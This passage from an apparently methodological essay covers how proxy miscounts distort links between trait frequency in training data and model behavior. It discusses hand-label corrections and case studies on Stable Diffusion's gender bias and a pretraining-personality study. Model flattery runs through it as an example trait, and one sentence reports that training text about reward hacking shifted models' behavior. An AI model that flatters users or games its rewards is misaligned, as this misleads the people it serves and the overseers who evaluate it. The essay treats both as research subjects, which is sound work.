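The difference disappears at the tipping point, where the recall for hedging is ten times the recall for flattery, such as 0.6 and 0.06. If the ratio were higher, flattery would be the more common trait.

In the audit, recall is 0.6 for hedging and 0.3 for flattery. Correcting for recall reduces the measured ratio of 10 to 10 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 5, so hedging is still five times as common as flattery. With a precision of 80% for both, the true totals are about 66,700 documents for hedging and 13,300 for flattery.

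The ranking of the two traits therefore stays the same, but the slope changes. If the model scores 20 points higher on hedging than on flattery, the slope from the proxy counts is 20 points per tenfold increase in frequency. A fivefold difference is only 0.7 of a tenfold step on the logarithmic axis, so the corrected slope is about 29 points per tenfold increase.

The recalls are estimates. If each is based on 30 hand-labelled expressions, with 18 found for hedging and 9 for flattery, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 2.7 to 9.3. The whole interval is above one, so even this small audit makes it unlikely that unequal recall erased the difference. Estimating the slope well would require a larger audit.

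The researcher also has to check the proxy's precision. If it were 40% for hedging and 80% for flattery, the fivefold difference would shrink to a factor of 2.5. And she has to draw the 30 expressions from a sample that includes documents the proxy rejected. If she collected them from a list made by a similar classifier, both recalls would look too high, and their ratio could be wrong.

### Combining hand labels with machine labels

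A tipping-point calculation shows whether a conclusion could still hold despite errors in the proxy, but researchers can also use hand labels to correct the estimate directly. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in 2023. They ran four simulations of regressions with 1,000 to 10,000 observations, of which 100 to 400 had hand labels. A classifier measured the predictor in two simulations and the outcome in the other two. In a frequency–behavior plot, the predictor would be frequency. Within each pair, the classifier's errors were random in one simulation and related to other variables in the other.

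The researchers compared four corrections with two simple approaches: using only the hand labels and trusting the machine labels. In all four simulations, the hand labels alone gave the right answer on average but with wide error bars, and the machine labels alone gave biased answers. Three of the corrections worked when the classifier measured the predictor with random errors, but only two worked when its errors were related to the outcome (differential error). When the classifier measured the outcome, only the researchers' own method, maximum likelihood adjustment, worked.

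Maximum likelihood adjustment uses the hand labels to model how the classifier's answer depends on the true label and on the other variables. For each document without a hand label, it weights both possible true labels by their probability. This method succeeded, but it needs a correct model of the classifier's errors. A method that used only summary figures such as precision and recall failed in all four simulations. Those figures don't show whether errors depend on the outcome. The simulations assume that the hand labels are all correct.

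Two other methods from 2023 need no model of the errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of machine labels with a small set of hand labels and make no assumptions about the program that supplied the machine labels. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the formula for an average, which in the terms used here is:

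corrected frequency = f-hat + average of (hand label − machine label)

The first term covers the whole corpus, and the second covers the hand-labeled documents. If the classifier flags 5% of the corpus but flags 2 percentage points more of the hand-labeled documents than the readers do, the corrected frequency is 3%. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this correction doesn't require separate estimates of recall and the false-positive rate.

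The method assumes that the hand-labelled documents are a random sample from the same corpus and that the classifier was not trained on them. A researcher with only one small set of hand labels for both training and correction can use the version in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023). It trains the classifier on part of the labels, corrects with the rest, and then rotates the parts. Zrnic and Candès found that this makes better use of the labels than setting some aside permanently for training.

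Prediction-powered inference works well for common traits. With the example classifier and a trait found in 20% of documents, it needs just over a quarter as many hand labels as an estimate from hand labels alone. For a trait found in 0.1% of documents, it makes the estimate less precise, because the classifier's many false positives add noise to the correction. With 1,000 hand labels, the standard error is about 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for the hand labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by choosing how much weight to give the machine labels. For the rare trait, the best weight is about 0.14, and the standard error is only about 6% smaller than without a classifier.

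Design-based supervised learning (DSL) is more useful for rare traits because it allows the researcher to read some kinds of document more often than others. It first predicts the label of every document from the machine label and other information. For documents that people have read, it then adjusts the prediction:

corrected label = prediction + (hand label − prediction) / chance of selection

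In the lowest group of the audit above, each document had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. If the prediction for a selected document is 0.002, its corrected label is about 998 if a reader finds that it is flattering and about −2 if not. These labels make no sense individually, but the average label across the corpus equals the true frequency in expectation, however bad the predictions are.

DSL requires the researcher to know each document's chance of selection, and that chance must never be zero. An audit that skips documents with scores near zero breaks this rule. The 200-document test set that Ceron and colleagues drew from pretraining data also breaks it, because they selected documents close in meaning to statements about policy. The test set is useful for checking the classifier on political text, but researchers couldn't use it with DSL to correct a count over the whole corpus.

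The hand labels also have to be accurate. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced DSL, reports low bias across 18 labeling tasks but warns that the method is sensitive to errors in the hand labels. Accurate labeling is probably the hardest requirement to meet for a trait like flattery, because readers often disagree about it. Software is less of an obstacle, since *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists several packages, including one for DSL that can correct both predictors and outcomes.

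These corrections don't always help. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared DSL and prediction-powered inference on four datasets, with labels from four language models. On average, both methods came closer to the result of hand-labelling everything than the hand-labelled subset alone did. DSL usually did better than prediction-powered inference, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than the hand-labelled subset alone, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 hand labels.

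*LUCID* found a larger benefit from DSL. With 200 hand labels, DSL's error was less than a seventh of the error from hand labels alone. The advantage had disappeared by about 1,200 labels, and between roughly 2,900 and 17,000 labels, using hand labels alone was slightly more accurate than DSL.

Baumann and colleagues were less favorable to the corrections. They tested 21 ways of using hand labels to prevent wrong conclusions. Replacing some machine labels with hand labels, without further correction, still produced a false difference in 30–38% of cases where there was none. With 100 hand labels and no machine labels, the rate was about 10%. DSL also reduced false differences, and a related method, confidence-driven inference, brought them down to the intended 5%. But the corrections increased the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture.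 Using 1,000 hand labels alone worked best overall, reducing wrong conclusions to about 20%. Choosing the labeling model by its accuracy on hand-labeled texts, instead of always using GPT-4o, helped by only about four percentage points.

These results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Baumann and colleagues counted wrong conclusions about statistical significance, while the other two studies measured how far estimates were from the correct values. Baumann's datasets were also small, with at most about 10,000 texts and often far fewer, so 1,000 hand labels could cover much of the data. But in a corpus of billions of documents, even finding examples of a rare trait requires a classifier.

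None of these tests involved a plot of many traits. To apply the corrections to such a plot, a researcher would correct each trait's frequency separately and then refit the line. The corrected frequencies would be right on average, but each would carry random error from its small set of hand labels, and that error flattens the slope. She knows roughly how large the error is, so she can adjust the slope for it. Some of the rarest traits may have corrected frequencies of zero or below, which can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis.

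## When a reported relationship is an artifact of the proxy

A link between frequency and behavior is an artifact of the proxy if replacing the proxy counts with the true frequencies would make it vanish or reverse. The link may instead be real but misestimated in size or shape, or it may hold for what the proxy counts, such as discussion of flattery, but not for flattery itself.

### The evidence for each verdict

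Suppose a researcher reports that models score 20 points higher on a trait for every tenfold increase in the trait's count. She then has people label a sample of documents for each trait, uses the labels to correct the frequencies, and refits the line. The table shows three possible results.

| Corrected slope | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 to 6 | Artifact: any remaining slope is far smaller than the one reported |
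| 9 | 4 to 14 | Real, but overstated |
| 9 | −8 to 26 | Undecided |

The last two rows differ only in the width of the interval. A corrected slope that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the original slope was an artifact, because the hand-labelled sample may be too small. A plausible explanation based on counting errors isn't proof either. For example, keyword recall might rise with the behavior score, but someone has to measure whether it does.

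A control in which every trait has the same true frequency can also support the conclusion that a reported relationship is an artifact, if the proxy produces a slope in the control as steep as the reported one.

A single plot can give rise to several claims, and each verdict applies to only one of them. In the earlier classifier example, the upward trend was real, the measured slope was too steep, and the apparent threshold was an artifact.

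To show that a link holds for discussion of a trait but not for the trait itself, a researcher has to count the two separately and check which one the model's behavior varies with. Discussion can affect behavior, as Hu and colleagues found with reward hacking. In ordinary text, discussion and expressions of a trait may well rise and fall together, so separating them usually takes a training experiment. A developer who doesn't know which one matters might delete complaints about flattery and leave the flattery itself in the training data.

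### Women, mechanics and Stable Diffusion

The best-documented case involves Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written prompts and was trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examines whether the model exaggerates the gender imbalances in its training images.

They generated 500 images for each of 62 occupations with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For comparison, they took 500 random training images per occupation whose captions contained its name. A program labelled the person in each image as a man or a woman, and its labels matched the majority view of human readers for 98% of 200 images. The researchers then calculated, with both figures as percentages:

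amplification = |women in generated images − 50| − |women in training images − 50|

If 25% of the training images of an occupation show women but only 10% of the generated ones do, the share of women goes from 25 to 40 points below an even split, so the amplification is 15 points. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average amplification was 12.57 points, excluding occupations that leaned towards women in one set of images and towards men in the other.

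The labels were accurate, but the keyword selected the wrong images for the comparison. The prompts never stated gender, but people who write captions tend to mention it when it is unexpected. Among the training images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated gender, compared with 30% of those for men.

Women made up 17.6% of the mechanics in the sample (88 of 500 images). Removing the images whose captions state a gender would leave about 28 women and 288 men, or about 9% women. When the prompt asked for the face of a mechanic, 1.6% of the generated images showed women. The amplification for that prompt is 16 percentage points when measured against the full sample, but only about 7 when measured against the images whose captions, like the prompt, don't state a gender.

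Seshadri and colleagues illustrate the same effect with an example in which women appear in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones. The 25% combines images whose captions state a gender, 40% of which show women, with images whose captions don't, 10% of which show women. The generated images match the second group, so comparing them with that group alone shows no amplification.

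The results for engineers are less clear-cut. Women made up 20.6% of the engineers in the sample, but no more than 2.6% of those generated by any prompt. Even if the baseline were 10%, amplification would exceed 7 percentage points.

Captions and prompts also differed in meaning. A search for "president" returned the heads of a business association and a cricket board, while the model mostly drew national leaders. The researchers therefore also tried selecting the 500 captions for each occupation closest in meaning to the prompts.

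| Training captions used for comparison | Amplification, version 1.4 | Amplification, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions closest to the prompts | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest captions that don't state a gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification in version 1.4 therefore came from the choice of captions. The remaining 4.35 points vary widely by prompt. For the face prompt, 1.11 points remained, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while 8.72 remained for "a portrait photo". The amplification seems real but much smaller than it first appeared.

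In the reverse test, which used the training captions themselves as prompts, the amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure is low partly because 59.5% of the captions stated a gender, which the model followed 98% of the time. Among captions that didn't state one, the amplification was 2.05 points. Both figures are small but significantly above zero.

Matching could also hide real amplification, because choosing training images that look more and more like the model's output would close the gap whether or not the model amplified anything. Seshadri and colleagues reduced this risk by matching captions rather than images, and by measuring similarity with a text model other than the one in Stable Diffusion.

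### The question a user would ask

A user who asks for a picture of a mechanic will almost always get a man, however the training captions were worded. Women made up nearly a fifth of the mechanics in the sampled training images, so the model's output shows a narrower range of people than its training data. Comparing the output with all the captions is right for anyone concerned about that narrowing, and for them the 12.57-point figure isn't an error.

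It becomes an error when someone uses it to explain what causes the gap. The matched comparison suggests that much of the gap arises because captions mention gender selectively and prompts leave it out. Seshadri and colleagues therefore suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use, which would make little sense if the model simply exaggerated every imbalance.

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion and compared them with the US workforce. Women's share of the images was on average 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the workforce, depending on the version. Women hold 48% of jobs in science but made up only 1–18% of the generated scientists. These gaps matter for anyone who uses the images, but they can't show whether the imbalance was already in the training data.

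The workforce figures are also an imperfect proxy. Gupta and Brown compare "cleaner" with a figure of 46% women, which averages janitors (about 29%) and housekeeping cleaners (about 89%), but nobody knows which job the model associates with the word.

### What later studies add

A link between training images and output can be strong even when the measured amplification is mostly wrong. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to label the apparent gender of people across a collection of about 400 million images. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in images whose captions contained the word. This share accounted for about 64% of the variation between categories in how often Stable Diffusion drew women.

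The study describes this kind of result as the training data predicting 60–70% of the model's gender bias. That figure concerns differences between categories, not the size of the imbalance in any of them. If a model doubled every category's distance from 50%, the training data would still predict its output perfectly despite the large amplification. Seshadri's result and Girrbach's are therefore compatible.

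The strength of the link also depended on the test. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the share of variation explained ranged from 57% to 71%, depending on which photographs of men and women the researchers used. The share was lower for a second list of categories, probably because that list contained more adjectives, which often occur in captions that aren't about people. The names of traits are often adjectives too, so a keyword count of traits is likely to include such captions.

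Settings unrelated to the training data can also change the result. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained image models on handwritten digits. They assigned each digit a background color and used that color in 90% of the images, so the frequency was known without counting error. The same trained model reproduced the pairing either more or less than 90% of the time, depending on how many steps it took to generate an image.

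In Stable Diffusion 2.1, increasing the number of steps raised the share of men among generated lawyers from 94.9% to 98.7%. This 3.8-point change is nearly as large as the 4.35 points that remained in the study of 62 occupations, although it concerns one occupation and a different model version. A language model's answers also depend on how it samples words, so a small gap between its training text and its behavior may disappear when the sampling settings change.

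The classifier's cut-off can also cause part of a small gap between a trait's frequency in real and generated images. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoided mismatched captions by using photographs that already had labels to train models that take no prompt. They used one classifier for both the real and the generated images. The frequency of clear-cut attributes of celebrities' faces differed between the two sets by about 0.7 percentage points on average, compared with at least 3.25 points for attributes that come in degrees.

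Zhang and colleagues explain that many images lie close to the cut-off for a graded attribute, so a slight shift in the images moves many of them across it. Flattery and caution also come in degrees, so a difference of three or four percentage points between how often a corpus and a model show such a trait could reflect where the researcher put the cut-off.

### Imperative sentences as a measure of extraversion

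A 2026 study of machine personality claims a causal link between the style of training text and the traits of the resulting model. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on different kinds of text to produce 11 variants, including a "Legal Analyst" trained on court documents and a "Technical Communicator" trained on programming forums and code. Each variant then answered a personality questionnaire of about 1,000 statements that scored it from 1 to 5 on each of five traits.

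The researchers also measured five features of style in 200,000-token samples of the training text and treated each as a proxy for a trait. They used the share of imperative sentences, such as "Fix the syntax error", as a proxy for extraversion, on the theory that commands teach a model to be assertive. They used detachment, defined as more third-person pronouns than first- and second-person ones, as a proxy for low agreeableness.

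The study mostly explains the variants one at a time, but its tables contain the numbers needed to calculate how each feature correlates with its trait.

| Feature of the text | Trait | Expected direction | Correlation across the 11 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of imperative sentences | Extraversion | Positive | −0.32 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Openness | Positive | −0.13 |
| Average sentence length | Conscientiousness | Positive | 0.34 |
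| Variation in sentiment | Neuroticism | Positive | −0.32 |
| Detachment | Agreeableness | Negative | −0.09 |

With 11 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 in absolute value to be statistically significant. All five correlations are well below that, and three have the opposite sign from the one expected.

The Business Advisor and Technical Communicator variants are especially hard to reconcile with the claim. They trained on text with similar values for all five features, including 6.1% and 5.2% imperative sentences, but their scores differ by 0.19 points on extraversion and 0.20 on agreeableness. Those gaps are about three quarters of the range across all variants on each trait.

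These differences may be mostly noise. If the questionnaire has about 200 statements per trait, a model that answers at random will score 3 on average, with a standard error of about 0.1. The variants' extraversion scores run from 2.91 to 3.16 and have a standard deviation of about 0.1. The response bias that Meyer and colleagues found may affect these scores too.

The study's theory is flexible enough to accommodate its exceptions. The "Scientific Mathematician" had by far the highest share of imperatives, 12.1%, but scored 2.99 on extraversion, below the original model's 3.33. The researchers attribute this to the many personal pronouns in its text, as in "we denote", which they say made it agreeable instead. The Technical Communicator's text also used many personal pronouns, but that variant scored low on agreeableness, which they attribute to the swings of sentiment in technical forums.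 Either explanation could be right, but five features can be combined to explain almost any scores from 11 models, so the explanations need testing on new models.

The study also links personality to ability. Extraversion correlated with results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, at 0.43 for science and technology and 0.48 for social science. Neither correlation is statistically significant. With only 12 data points, including the original model, a single correlation would have to reach about 0.58, and the threshold should be higher because the researchers calculated dozens.

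The researchers include some useful checks. They compare every variant with the original model, give exact formulas for the style measures, and acknowledge that their results rest on a single base model. Each text sample also contains roughly 9,000 to 15,000 sentences, enough to estimate the share of imperatives well.

More important checks are missing. The tables give one score per variant, with no repeated training runs to measure chance variation. No hand-labelled sample shows that imperatives are related to extraversion in text, and it seems doubtful that they are, since an imperative like "Solve for x" doesn't express extraversion.

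Training on a chosen corpus is an intervention, which is presumably why the researchers call the link causal. But court documents and programming forums differ in subject, vocabulary and format as well as in their share of imperatives, so the design could show that a whole corpus changed a model's answers, but not that the imperatives did. To test the effect of imperatives, the researchers would have to rewrite them as statements in one corpus, leave everything else unchanged, and train on both the original and the rewritten version.

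None of the three verdicts fits this claim yet. The tables show no reliable link between imperatives and extraversion scores, so there is no link that could be an artifact.

### Removing text

Some experiments change the training text directly, for example by rewriting part of the corpus. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a way to run them with little compute. The researcher returns to a checkpoint saved during pretraining, modifies the relevant documents in the next batch of text, resumes training, and compares the result with the original model. Any difference beyond chance variation is the effect of the modification. How much that effect reveals about the trait is limited by how well the researcher chose which documents to modify.

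Deleting flagged documents tests the effect of removing the whole flagged set, including documents flagged by mistake. Kandpal and colleagues could interpret their deletions fairly easily because they deleted documents that named both entities in a fact. Tice and colleagues' blocklist removed so much other text that the cause of the improvement remained unclear.

Suppose 200,000 documents in a corpus express a trait. The proxy flags 100,000 documents, of which 20,000 express it. A researcher deletes every flagged document and retrains the model, which removes only a tenth of the documents that express the trait. If the model's score rises by 20 points for each tenfold increase in frequency, the deletion should lower the score by less than one point. If she saw no change, she could conclude almost nothing about whether the trait's frequency matters.

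A fall of 10 points would be just as hard to interpret. Deleting the 80,000 wrongly flagged documents would be the more likely cause, but the 20,000 real expressions might have been unusually influential. She could test this by deleting a similar set of documents without the trait from another copy of the corpus.

### Inserting text

Inserting documents avoids this problem because the researcher knows what she has added. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses this design to test whether seeing a name more often with a particular keyword makes a model prefer that association later. Every dose starts from the same checkpoint and differs only in how unequal the exposure is. The design also mirrors the assignment within each pair of people so that neither name has a built-in advantage.

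The preference rose with the dose in all nine combinations of model and random seed, but the average slope was about ten times steeper for a Ministral model (0.531) than for a Llama model (0.054). The experiment is good evidence that relative frequency can have an effect and that one model's slope may not apply to another. It also used continued training, so it doesn't show how the models learned from their original corpora.

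Researchers who add a known number of documents showing a trait to a corpus may still not know the total. Suppose a keyword search finds 1,000 flattering documents in a corpus that really contains 100,000. A researcher adds 9,000 more and believes she has increased the model's exposure tenfold. She expects the score to rise by 20 points, but it rises by less than one because the true increase is 9%. She might then conclude that models hardly learn flattery from text. Gaber and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented facts, which were absent from the corpus until they were added. Flattery can't be studied this way because every large web corpus already contains some.

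Inserted text may also be more explicit than natural text, because researchers usually have a language model write it, and a model asked for flattering letters will probably produce blatant ones. If one blatant letter affects the trained model as much as ten ordinary ones, a developer who relies on the experiment will overestimate the effect of ordinary flattery. Mun and colleagues showed in controlled training that the form of examples can matter even when their number stays the same. Gandhi and colleagues' rewritten mathematical text raises a similar doubt. The safest remedy is to insert real passages that human readers have identified as showing the trait, in several different amounts.

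Experiments can also hold the counts fixed. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) describes a test of TVS, a measure meant to respond to changes over time in the evidence for an answer. The researchers trained small models on synthetic texts from eight invented eras. They kept the numbers of tokens, entities and answers the same and changed only how support for each answer was distributed across the eras. TVS rose from 0.229 to 0.351, with an increase in all five repetitions. Because the counts were fixed, a difference in overall frequency can't explain the increase.

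The same approach could separate the effect of discussing a trait from the effect of expressing it. A researcher could train one model on added flattering letters, a second on the same amount of text that discusses flattery without flattering anyone, and a third on the same amount of unrelated text. If only the second model flattered more than the third, the link would hold for discussion of flattery but not for flattery itself.

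Showing that inserted text clearly changes a model's behavior doesn't validate an earlier plot of many traits. In the keyword example, adding a million flattering letters to the corpus might well make the model flatter more, but the slope in the original plot would still be an artifact of uneven recall.
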